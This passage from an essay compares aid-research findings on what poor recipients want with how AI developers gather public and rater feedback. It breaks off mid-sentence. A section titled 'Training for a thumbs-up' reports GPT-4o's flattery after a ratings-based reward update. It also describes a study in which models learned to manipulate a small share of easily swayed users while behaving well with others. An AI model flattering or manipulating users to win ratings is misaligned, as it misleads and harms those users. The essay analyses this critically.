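| Farm training | 1,500 | 10,000 | 29,100 |
| Maize seed and fertiliser | 3,700 | 10,000 | 15,100 |
| Cabbage seed and fertiliser | 7,600 | 10,000 | 23,000 |
| 25 chicks | 12,000 | 20,000 | 38,800 |

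The median valuation was the same for three programmes whose costs differed by a factor of five, which suggests that many people were just naming a large round number.

About six months later, interviewers found 96% of the participants again. People's valuations had barely predicted how much more they would gain from a programme than from cash. Shapiro compared people who valued their programme at 6.5 times its cost with people who valued it at 1.25 times. The programme's effect on monthly consumption was only about 13 shillings larger for the first group, and average consumption was about 4,500 shillings per person. People who received whichever option they had valued more did no better on food security, assets or psychological wellbeing than people who received the other option.

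Cash and the programmes had similar economic effects, but people who received cash scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on an index of autonomy, dignity and trust. They were more likely to say that the aid suited their problems and that the organisation had treated them as individuals, and less likely to say it had treated them with contempt.

Other answers in the index were less favourable to cash. People who received it were no more likely to say they made the important decisions in their lives, and they were 6 percentage points less likely to feel they could ask the organisation for what they needed. The cash arrived by phone, whereas staff handed over the chicks and seeds in person, so contact with staff may explain some of the difference. In Kibera, people offered groceries felt more respected than people offered money. How an agency gives aid can matter to recipients even when it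 makes no difference to what they eat or own.

### What the experiment can't show

Shapiro concludes that the data rule out any meaningful effect of giving people what they value most. That is too strong, because the aid was small. The average package cost about $65. If a household of five spent that evenly over six months, each person would consume

65 / (5 × 6) ≈ $2.20

more per month, or about 5% of average consumption. In the trial's public registration, Shapiro (2017), in *Evaluating the impact of recipient choice in aid provision*, gives 5% as roughly the smallest difference in consumption that the trial could reliably detect. So the trial could easily have missed the benefit of a better match unless that benefit was about as large as the aid itself.

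The trial also had no group that received nothing. If neither the cash nor the programmes had any lasting effect, giving people their preferred option couldn't have had one either. Shapiro timed the second survey for the harvest, when the chicks were also old enough to sell, but farm training could bring benefits over many years.

The biggest problem is that people's answers may not have reflected what they wanted. Shapiro counted 95% of those who received farm training as getting the option they valued more. But in the companion study described earlier, most people took the cash when they had a real choice, even though their earlier answers implied they would choose the programme. Shapiro acknowledges that errors in the valuations could hide a link between valuations and benefits but thinks the errors would have to be severe, and the companion study suggests they may have been.

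The experiment is therefore good evidence against using this kind of question to decide who gets which programme, but much weaker evidence that people don't know what is good for them. Shapiro cites two studies that used other methods, in which people's valuations did predict results. In Malawi, landholders who showed in an auction that they would accept less money to grow trees kept more of the trees alive than landholders chosen at random. In Ghana, people who were willing to pay more for a water filter benefited more from it.

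### Cheap goods that few people buy

A stronger reason to doubt people's choices is that many won't pay even a small price for goods that protect their health. J-PAL's *Free Distribution or Cost Sharing?* describes an experiment by the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas, who supplied 16 Kenyan clinics with insecticide-treated bed nets for pregnant women. Some clinics gave the nets away, and others charged up to about a tenth of the market price. Raising the price from nothing to $0.60 reduced the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points.

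The women who got a free net were as likely to use it as those who had paid, even though a health ministry might conclude that most of these women didn't want one. Anaemia is a common sign of malaria, and women who paid more were no more anaemic, so charging didn't direct the nets to the women who needed them most. NBER's *Subsidies for Health Products* reports similar results for shoes, soap and vitamins in four countries. Demand fell sharply as prices rose, but people used the products whatever they had paid. Free nets did much better than India's free latrines, perhaps because a latrine has a pit that someone will have to empty.

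Many people may have lacked the money for a net. *Determinants of household demand for bed nets in a rural area* reports that in southern Mozambique, cost was the reason people most often gave for not owning one. Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have as well as how much they want the net.

Deworming is a harder case, because parents may have had good reasons to refuse. The pills can cause stomach ache and vomiting, and the benefits to a child appear slowly. Kremer and Miguel estimate that three quarters of the benefit comes from reducing the spread of worms, and so goes largely to other people. They also asked parents which people they talked to, and checked which of those contacts had children in schools where treatment had started early. Each such contact made a parent's child about 3 percentage points less likely to take the pills. Parents with more of these contacts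 were also more likely to call the pills "not effective".

Kremer and Miguel think parents were learning how little of the benefit went to their own families. If so, parents who refused may have been right about their own child, even though the village would have been better off if everyone had accepted. An agency that asks each family separately can't learn whether people would want a programme that treats everyone. When the charity first proposed the free programme at meetings of parents and teachers, every school community agreed to take part.

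### Asking again after people have tried it

People may also refuse something because they have never used it. Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, tested this with 1,120 Kenyan households and a new bed net that was sturdier and more comfortable than those in shops. Each household received a voucher for a net at a randomly chosen price, from nothing to $3.80. Nearly everyone offered a free net took it, but only 7% of those offered one at $3.80 bought it. A year later, Dupas offered all the households in four of the six areas another net at $2.30.

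Dupas found no sign that people who once got a bed net cheaply would refuse to pay more for one later, though aid workers often worry that subsidies have this effect. About 14% of households that had faced a higher price in the first year bought a net in the second. Households that had been offered the first net for about $0.75 or less were 7 percentage points more likely to buy one.

That result is only weakly significant, but it probably understates how much people had learned. Most households in the cheap group already owned one of the new nets, and a second net is usually worth less than a first. After adjusting for this and for the protection people get from their neighbours' nets, Dupas estimated that a year's experience raised demand as much as a 30% price cut would. The estimate depends heavily on how much less a second net is assumed to be worth.

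People took time to learn about the health benefits. Two months after getting the net, 26% of those who thought it better than their old ones mentioned that it prevented illness, and after a year 40% did. A bottle of chlorine lasts only about a month, which is long enough to notice the taste but not a fall in cases of diarrhoea. Dupas therefore expects a single free bottle to have little effect on later demand, and in an earlier Kenyan experiment it had no effect on demand two years later.

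When someone has never used a product, her refusal is weak evidence of whether it would help her. An agency can let her try it for free and then ask again, though she may like it less after trying it, as some parents did with deworming. Telling people about the benefits seems to work less well. In the Kenyan schools, intensive health lessons didn't change how children protected themselves from worms.

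People may also just favour what they are used to, as in Ecuador. In *Determinants of choosing in-kind benefits over cash*, Nepalese farmers chose between 1,000 rupees and goods worth at least as much. Farmers who had received goods before were more likely to choose goods, and those who had received cash were less likely to. A preference is more informative if the person has tried both options.

Some decisions don't allow a trial. A family can't move out of a valley for a year to see whether it would mind being displaced by a dam. Its refusal should count for more in such cases, even if it is only guessing that it would be worse off, because the agency can't undo the move if the guess is right.

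### Learning to want less

People can also be so used to going without something that they stop wanting it. The political theorist Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference, and compared it to the fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The term now covers preferences formed by adjusting to deprivation or a lack of options.

A woman who has always eaten after her husband and sons may tell a surveyor that she is satisfied and doesn't need much food, even if she is underfed. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with lasting deprivation often learn to want only what they can realistically get, so an agency that relies on their wishes may give the least help to the people who have adjusted most to deprivation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised the same problem about women's preferences. Both want policymakers to look at people's capabilities,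 meaning what they are really able to do and be, such as being well nourished or getting an education.

But an outsider who can call any unwelcome answer "adaptive" never has to accept it. The philosopher Serene Khader takes this danger seriously but still thinks the idea is useful. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls a preference adaptive only if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing (a minimally good life), the person formed it in conditions that make such a life difficult, and we have reason to think they might change it if they examined it and lived in better conditions.

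Khader also warns that outsiders often mistake a choice between bad options for a preference. A woman may have unprotected sex with her husband, despite the risk of HIV, because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. She doesn't want the risk, and teaching her to value her health more would not address the problem.

Khader's *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* discusses a teenage girl who leaves school to marry. If there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school, marriage may be her best chance of escaping severe poverty, but policymakers may conclude that girls like her need higher aspirations. Other girls leave because of violence at school. A programme that makes a girl stay in a violent classroom, or refuses her a loan because she left school, can do her serious harm.

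Khader rejects the view that oppressed people lack autonomy. We usually defer to people because we think they can decide for themselves, so someone who thinks poor women cannot has little reason to ask why they chose as they did. Khader wants agencies to work out with women what would improve their lives, and to change the conditions those women face. An agency should remove a bad option, such as early marriage, only if it offers an alternative that the girl herself considers realistic.

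The reviewer objects to how Khader argues that people have autonomy. Treating someone as lacking it may be disrespectful and harmful, but that doesn't prove she has it. The reviewer also doubts that a reasonable choice between bad options should count as an adaptive preference, and *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* argues the same about a mother who marries off a daughter she can't feed. Khader admits that her theory doesn't deal well with people who still reject a better life after discussing it.

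Another difficulty is that outsiders are the first to judge whether a preference is adaptive, and the World Bank's survey of its staff suggests that outsiders often misjudge how poor people think. But Khader's third condition at least allows a check. If an agency improves a woman's circumstances and she still wants the same thing, the agency has much less reason to call her preference adaptive.

### When should an agency overrule people?

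Some people think aid should satisfy the preferences recipients actually have. This approach makes it hard for an agency to pass off its own wishes as the recipients'. It can also take into account that people may have only bad options. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* contrasts Nussbaum's view with that of the philosopher Harriet Baber, who explains apparently self-defeating choices as rational responses to limited options. On Baber's view, the girl who marries needs better options rather than better preferences. But an agency that simply followed people's choices would have stopped supplying nets to women who did not buy them but used them when they got them for free.

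Another view is that aid should satisfy informed preferences, or what people would want if they understood their options. This works well for the nets, which people can try, but less well for goods they can't. Nobody can observe what a better-informed person would have said about those goods, and an agency will be tempted to assume she would have agreed with it.

Others think aid should promote welfare or capabilities, whatever people say they want. An agency that does so can take into account the benefits of deworming to neighbours, and the interests of children whose parents decide for them. It can also be confidently wrong, like the officials who chose foods for Mexican families and hardly improved their children's health. Focusing on capabilities limits the damage somewhat, because the aim is to give people an opportunity that they can turn down. A school can offer free deworming pills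 without making anyone take them. But the agency has still decided to spend the money on pills, when parents might have preferred a teacher.

For cheap goods that people can try and refuse, these views mostly agree that the agency should offer the good free and see whether people use it. They conflict more when an agency wants to compel people or take an option away. If a woman refuses a bed net for herself, the agency has little reason to overrule her beyond its belief that it knows better. The village has a stronger reason to insist when a parent refuses deworming pills for her child, who may stay infected and spread worms to other children.

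## How are people affected by AI asked what they want?

AI companies collect a great many opinions, but most come from people who use their products or whom they pay. AI also affects other people. For example, a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to write an eviction letter may never find out, and can't refuse the chatbot the way a woman at a clinic can refuse a bed net. The company that built the chatbot could still ask tenants what they think of such letters.

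### Choosing the better answer

The most common kind of feedback is very simple. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The scores have to predict people's choices, usually through this formula:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(A's score − B's score))

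If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Some choices come from users, who click on the answer they like. Others come from paid raters, who follow the company's written guidelines on what makes an answer good, so their choices partly reflect what the company wants. The group of raters may also be small. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and most were English speakers in the United States or South-East Asia.

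A landlord who has a chatbot write an eviction letter may rate it, but the tenant who receives it won't. Raters can say which of two letters is better, but nobody asks them whether a chatbot should write such letters at all, or how much the tenant's interests should count. The scores can also hide disagreement. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one, the blunt answer gets the higher score, and the chatbot may learn to be blunt with everyone.

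### Asking the public about a chatbot's rules

Developers also train models to follow written rules, and some have asked the public to help write them. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs public consultations on AI. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They turned the popular proposals into a "constitution", a list of principles that Anthropic then used to train an experimental model. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

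Wein (2026) writes in *Good evidence as a starting point for more democratic technology* that this poll of Americans "greatly changed" Anthropic's moral approach. That may fairly describe the experimental constitution, but the product people use gained only one principle, which is a much smaller change.

OpenAI has also consulted the public several times. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes a June 2023 exercise in which 1,000 Americans completed a sentence about what they wanted to ensure when making AI safe. They compared pairs of statements and could add their own, according to Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results, which left it free to reject them.

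OpenAI had announced a grant programme the month before to find better ways of consulting people. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave them $100,000 each. The company's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports what they learned. One team had participants discuss rules for AI assistants and looked for proposals that people in opposing groups would support. All of the guidelines it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But each session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and the majority outvoted them.

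Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that the people they recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to approve of how AI models behave. OpenAI did not report changing any model as a result of the grants. It set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for using public input.

*Collective alignment* (2025) reports that team's main exercise so far, which concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The team recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. The team then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

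Participants agreed with the ranking model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches what people want, because OpenAI had already trained the model on human preference data. The model could have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people tend to like, even where the Model Spec was vague.

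OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A researcher read the answers and suggested new wording, and separately an AI model suggested wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer together. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, but couldn't have read the answers of a much larger group.

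Staff then adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. OpenAI says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules, which users can't override. It also acknowledges that it never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

### Surveys across the world

The Collective Intelligence Project has tried to make consultation routine. In 2025 it began running Global Dialogues roughly every two months, in which people answer questions about AI and react to each other's answers. It recruits them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and sessions last 15 to 60 minutes, according to its *Global Dialogues*. To combine the answers, it looks for views that different groups share as well as those with the most support overall.

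The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, while *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of the same year, reports six rounds with over 10,000 people. The project says one round had 1,000 participants from about 70 countries, which averages about 14 per country. That may be enough to describe broad patterns, but not to say what people in Kenya or Peru want.

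About 55% of participants trusted AI chatbots, but only 34% trusted the companies that make them. In the project's annual review, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 37% thought AI could do better than their government representatives. Differences in the wording or the group of participants may explain the gap, but the answer seems too unstable to base policy on. Both figures may also be too high if people who join online studies are unusually keen on AI, as the grant teams found.

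The project says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also turns public views into tests for AI models, and says these tests have influenced how developers tune the models. It doesn't identify a specific change, so outsiders can't easily check how much influence participants had.

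Anthropic has asked far more people, but only its own users. Over one week in December 2025, it invited everyone with an account to an interview with a version of Claude. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked them what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had helped them towards this, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. It adapted its follow-up questions to their answers.

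Claude also sorted the answers, putting each person's main wish into one category. The largest category was doing better work, at 19%. People could have several worries, and the most common were that AI is unreliable (27%) and that it will harm jobs or the economy (22%). The open questions let people explain their answers. Many first said they wanted to work faster, but when Claude asked why, they said they wanted more time with their families.

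Anthropic acknowledges that active users are likely to think well of AI and that asking about hopes first may have made the answers more positive. Only about 2,000 participants were in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about 23,000 in North America. Those in Africa were about twice as likely to have no concerns. Anthropic suggests that its users in poorer countries may be early adopters who are excited about new technology, in which case their views are weak evidence of what their neighbours think. Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but it doesn't name any change to the model. It also planned a further study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing.

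Anthropic (2026) then published a survey of 51,993 Americans that was meant to reach people who don't use AI. The polling company YouGov had run it online in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population. Participants picked their three main hopes for AI from a list of 17 and said how much each of 20 possible harms worried them. Curing diseases was the most popular hope, and 64% were worried about job losses.

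That 64% isn't comparable to the share of Claude users who mentioned jobs or the economy, though it is nearly three times as large, because the Americans were shown a list and the Claude users had to raise the subject themselves. A better comparison is within the American survey, where 70% of people who didn't use AI were worried about job losses, compared with 54% of those who used it at work every day. A company that listened only to its most regular users would therefore underestimate how worried the public is. Anthropic mentions its policy proposals on AI safety and jobs alongside the results, but doesn't say that the survey changed them.

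### How much say participants have

Developers give sensible reasons for consulting the public. OpenAI says no single person or institution should decide how an ideal AI behaves for everyone, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that public feedback can help keep humanity in control of AI. Anthropic says AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to set the technology's direction. Chat records show how people use a chatbot, but not what they hope it will do for them or what they fear.

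Companies also have some reason to keep the final decision. Suppose a participant gives a high rank to an answer that helps someone write a persuasive political message. She is judging one message, but OpenAI has to consider what would happen if a campaign used the chatbot to write a million of them. But OpenAI didn't tell participants about such trade-offs, and it could have asked them to weigh the risk too. The public therefore has to trust the company to reject proposals only for good reasons. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The highest figure reported was 43%, for independent experts.

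Participants usually have little power in smaller projects too. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers whose authors said they had involved people in designing an AI system, including systems for schools, hospitals and public services.

| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help design the user interface | 80 |
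| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help decide the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the AI model itself | 8 |
| Take part throughout the project | 3 |
| Decide against using AI | 0 |

A hospital patient in such a project might help choose how a screen explains her risk score, but not which facts about her are used to calculate it. In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose most of the participants themselves, sometimes by asking friends.

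The zero in the last row is partly due to how the researchers chose the papers. If a community had persuaded a team to abandon its AI system, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing one. The other figures are harder to explain this way. Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on these projects, many of whom wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time, the money or their managers' support. One admitted often using "participatory" to mean two hours, but thought this was better than nothing. That is probably true if the two hours lead to a better system, but less clearly so if they also let a company present its decision as the community's.

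*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture. Of the 131 projects Mushkani collected, communities led 39 and only 6 were public consultations. But he included only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which left out many of the weakest. People helped define the problem in 85 of the projects but helped train the model in only 16. This seems reasonable, since a community probably cares more about what a system is for than how engineers train it. *The Right to AI* (2025), which looks at nine examples, is more doubtful and argues that many projects share knowledge with participants but not power.

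### Who is missing

Nearly all the large consultations took place online. Even Anthropic's American survey, which included people who don't use AI, covered only people with internet access. Leaving out people who are offline matters much more in Africa. Afrobarometer, a network that surveys public opinion across the continent, drew on surveys in 39 countries between 2021 and 2023 for *Digital divide in Africa closing but participation in digitalised economy still uneven* (2025). It concluded that a lack of devices, electricity, internet access or skills shuts a majority of Africans out of much of digital technology.

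People without the internet can still be affected by AI. A government can use an algorithm to decide who receives a cash payment, as in Togo, where researchers tested using phone records to select poor households. Some of those affected may not know what AI is. *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (The Conversation, 2025) reports that a third of the more than 3,000 South Africans surveyed had never heard of it.

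Afrobarometer usually interviews people face to face, so it could reach many people AI companies miss. But its recent survey of digital life covered internet use and online safety, not AI. It was conducted by telephone in seven countries, and only with people who already used the internet (Afrobarometer, *Africans are increasingly online*, 2026). Of those interviewed, 52% worried about the security of their personal information (Asunka and English, *Connected and Concerned*). AI wasn't among the new themes Afrobarometer announced for its 2026 surveys in up to 40 countries.

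Research ICT Africa's *After Access surveys* (2026) announced a more direct attempt, with new questions about how often Africans use AI, what they use it for, and how they think it affects jobs and productivity. The answers should show how people's experiences and opinions differ, but someone can say how AI affects jobs without saying what they want a government or company to do about it.

Language barriers also exclude people. OpenAI's Model Spec exercise accepted only people who could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. A team with an OpenAI grant held group discussions in the Philippines and found that speech-recognition software struggled to transcribe Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. An AI-run consultation may therefore have the most trouble recording the views of the people AI serves worst.

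Human interviewers and reviewers can fill some of this gap. In India, the Collective Intelligence Project worked with Microsoft Research and Karya, an organisation that pays people across the country for small digital tasks. Workers wrote and checked more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages on subjects such as health and farming, and made over 100,000 judgements of how well AI models answered. A developer can learn from this work that its model gives farmers bad advice in their own language, but not whether those farmers would rather have a better model or a visit from a crop expert.

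### A proposal from aid research

Wein works for IDinsight, which surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya for GiveWell about how they valued saving lives and raising incomes. In July 2026 he proposed similar research for AI. He wants researchers to ask people around the world, starting with the least connected, how they would weigh the benefits and risks of AI, and to keep asking as the technology changes. Governments and companies would use the answers before they design a system, while they can still change its purpose.

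Wein's examples are mostly decisions for governments. One is whether Kenya should spend scarce money on its own data centres, or use foreign ones and spend the money on basic infrastructure. Another is whether it should link its national identity system to an AI system that decides who gets welfare. Wein notes that Kenya's constitution requires public participation in policymaking, but says the country's AI plans have involved very little of it.

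These questions avoid some of the problems with asking about chatbots. Someone who has never heard of AI can still say whether she would accept a computer's decision about her welfare payment and whether she would want a person to hear her appeal, even though she couldn't usefully rank four chatbot answers. The decision also affects her directly, even if she never uses the system.

IDinsight is paid to do this kind of research, so it has an interest in finding more uses for it. Wein also makes the GiveWell work sound more influential than it was. He says the work is valuable because it feeds directly into GiveWell's models and budgets, but the new weights hardly changed GiveWell's recommendations in 2019. Still, GiveWell had a calculation that could use the answers, and most ministries writing an AI strategy have nothing like it.

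Wein recognises that data alone may change little. He describes IDinsight's research on women who process fish in Senegal, which mattered because campaigners used it to press the government for legal protection. An AI survey would probably need similar allies, or a ministry that agreed in advance which decision the answers could change. Kenya's government, for example, could ask people about linking identity records to welfare before signing a contract for the software, and publish its reasons if it goes against what most of them said.

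## Which findings from aid carry over to AI?

If Kenya's government asks people about linking identity records to welfare, it may have some of the same problems aid agencies had in villages. Knowing what caused those problems helps predict which ones will recur.

Aid researchers face a similar question when they consider moving a programme to a new country. The economists Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster give an example in *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2017). In Kenya, teenage girls who were taught how common HIV was among older men became less likely to get pregnant by an older man. Researchers considered whether the same lesson would work in Rwanda. But HIV was much rarer there, and girls greatly overestimated how common it was, so the true figures could have made older men seem safer.

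A finding from aid carries over to AI if its cause is also present there. For example, few Bhil women came to the Kribhco appraisals, partly because they were busy weeding. AI surveys are mostly online, so the weeding season matters less, but people with little free time may still be the least likely to answer. Evidence from AI itself counts for more than a similar cause. A transfer is well supported if researchers have observed the same thing with AI, plausible if the cause is present but the evidence is indirect, and untested if nobody has checked.

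### Guessing what people would say

Many World Bank staff were wrong about what poor people in Nairobi thought of vaccines, and working in a country office didn't seem to help. They probably filled gaps in their knowledge with shared assumptions that nobody corrected. Staff at AI companies could easily do the same, but nobody seems to have run a comparable test on them.

Some companies and aid agencies hope to use language models in place of survey respondents, so researchers have tested the models in that role. A researcher describes a person to the model, such as a 40-year-old woman in rural Kenya, and asks it to answer a question as she would. Repeating this for many people produces a simulated survey.

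These surveys are often badly wrong. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) had six models answer 60 questions from international surveys as people in 12 countries, including Kenya, Pakistan and Jordan. The estimates were off by an average of about 20 percentage points. Using several models didn't solve the problem, because 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all six. If 40% of Kenyans agree with a statement and every model estimates about 60%, the models' agreement makes the wrong answer look more reliable. Similarly, agreement between the World Bank's headquarters and country offices didn't show that they were right.

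Newer models don't necessarily simulate people's survey answers more accurately. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared the answers of 640 simulated people with those from a real survey on eight issues. Six models were off by 23 to 31 points, and GPT-6-sol was no closer than the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models how acceptable people in 90 societies would find 150 everyday situations, and compared the estimates with a survey of over 25,000 people, most of them students. The models estimated the differences between societies at about half their real size or less. They were also poor at identifying which societies minded a behaviour more, with an average correlation of 0.23 to 0.33, though they did better on kissing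 and flirting. None of them captured the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when the researchers asked in Arabic.

The errors don't all run in the same direction, so a company can't correct them with a simple rule. World Bank staff exaggerated how much poor people differed from everyone else, while Eriksson's models made societies look too similar. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated Americans' answers tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups. Smith's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports that the simulations were especially unreliable for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

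*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports the most encouraging result. The researchers asked four older models to predict what share of their compatriots people in 125 countries thought would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The best model was off by only about 5 points. But the researchers had given it survey data on how many people in each country were willing to give the money themselves, and a simple regression did about as well. When the model had only the country's name, its error was about 7.6 points.

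All four models were less accurate in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* also reports that accuracy varies with economic development. Eriksson and colleagues found the same pattern, but most of it disappeared once they adjusted for factors such as how unusual a society's norms were. Whatever the cause, people in a poor country with unusual norms still get bad predictions.

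GeoPoll, a survey company, tested in Kenya whether AI models could stand in for survey respondents. It interviewed over 1,000 people by phone about subjects including AI and humanitarian aid, then had several models answer as people with the same age, sex, education and location. It called the results "almost always wrong", though it sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in that conclusion. *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a more favourable test, in which a simulated refugee in Chad called Amina answered 80% of questions from a real survey correctly. At a workshop, one participant asked why anyone would need an AI refugee when millions of real refugees can tell their own stories.

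A larger test is under way. UN agencies, the World Bank and Stanford University planned a competition for August 2026 in which AI systems predict answers to unpublished surveys from 15 countries, according to MacLennan, Haupt and colleagues in *Can AI help us hear communities more clearly and efficiently?*

Models may still help researchers learn more from a real survey. When Zerhoudi used real answers from seven countries to correct a model's estimates for the other five, the average error fell from 19 points to 13. However, Wang (2026) found in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* that simply using regional averages from real surveys gave better estimates for European countries than two models did.

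The finding that outsiders mispredict people is therefore well supported for language models, but untested for the staff who build them. Working with local experts probably helps. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examines eight projects in seven countries, including a text-message service for about 350,000 women in Africa. The researchers concluded that human resources mattered more than technical expertise alone. But they interviewed developers and experts, not the women, farmers and patients who used the systems, so even this study relies on other people's accounts of what users need.

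### Training for a thumbs-up

Indian officials were rewarded for increasing the number of latrines, which they could do without getting more people to use them. AI clearly has the same problem of rewarding a number that is easier to raise than the goal itself. An official might still care whether people use the latrines, but training adjusts a model based only on its score, in whatever direction raises it.

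On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they told it. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in two posts that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company had made other changes at the same time and thought they might also have contributed to the flattery.

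The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users had tried it and liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. People on USAID's South African project had also noticed that the training sessions weren't working, even though attendance figures looked fine.

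GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that users complained within days. Milder flattery may go unnoticed because people like it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated its answers higher and trusted it more. A company that trains on such ratings would reward the flattery, and the ratings would not include the views of the other person in the conflict.

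A model could also get excellent average ratings while harming a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. Real users might respond differently.

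The case for applying this finding to AI is well supported, but it applies more to some targets than others. A mathematical proof that a computer can check is a fairly safe target, like vaccination, because a model can hardly pass the check without a valid proof. A thumbs-up is less safe, like a latrine count, because a model can earn one without helping the user.

### Who answers

People who have time, confidence or something to gain are more likely to take part in consultations, and there is no reason to expect them to want the same things as everyone else. In Sierra Leone, for example, men spoke twice as often as women at village meetings. AI consultations add barriers, such as the need to have an internet connection or to read English.

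*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reviews several attempts by researchers to include more people, including one that collected preferences from 1,500 English speakers and another that is surveying about 15,000 people in five countries. The most intensive attempt involved only 44 people, who had time to debate the rules they wanted. An organisation with a fixed budget often has to choose between hearing from many people briefly and a few in depth.

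An unrepresentative group matters only if its members hold different views from the people left out, and on AI they often do. In Anthropic's American survey, people who didn't use AI worried more about job losses than those who used it at work every day. The choice of raters may also affect how models answer. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with American opinion polls. Models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, which roughly fits what OpenAI had reported about its raters. The raters may not have caused the whole shift, because OpenAI also gave them guidelines on what to prefer.

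Village elites could steer a meeting from the inside, and organised groups can do something similar online, especially where anyone may take part. In 2017 the American communications regulator asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received over 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. These included 8.5 million from a pro-repeal campaign funded by broadband companies and 7.7 million from a single student who opposed the repeal. Users also manipulated Tay, a Microsoft AI chatbot from 2016 that learned from the messages people sent it. They worked together to teach it racist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

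Most large AI consultations invite a selected sample, which makes this kind of campaign harder. But paying people to join online surveys attracts respondents who make no effort to answer truthfully. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of screening them out. One, checking names against voter records, made the results less accurate because it removed genuine respondents.

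AI makes this kind of fraud much cheaper. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI bots, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could earn

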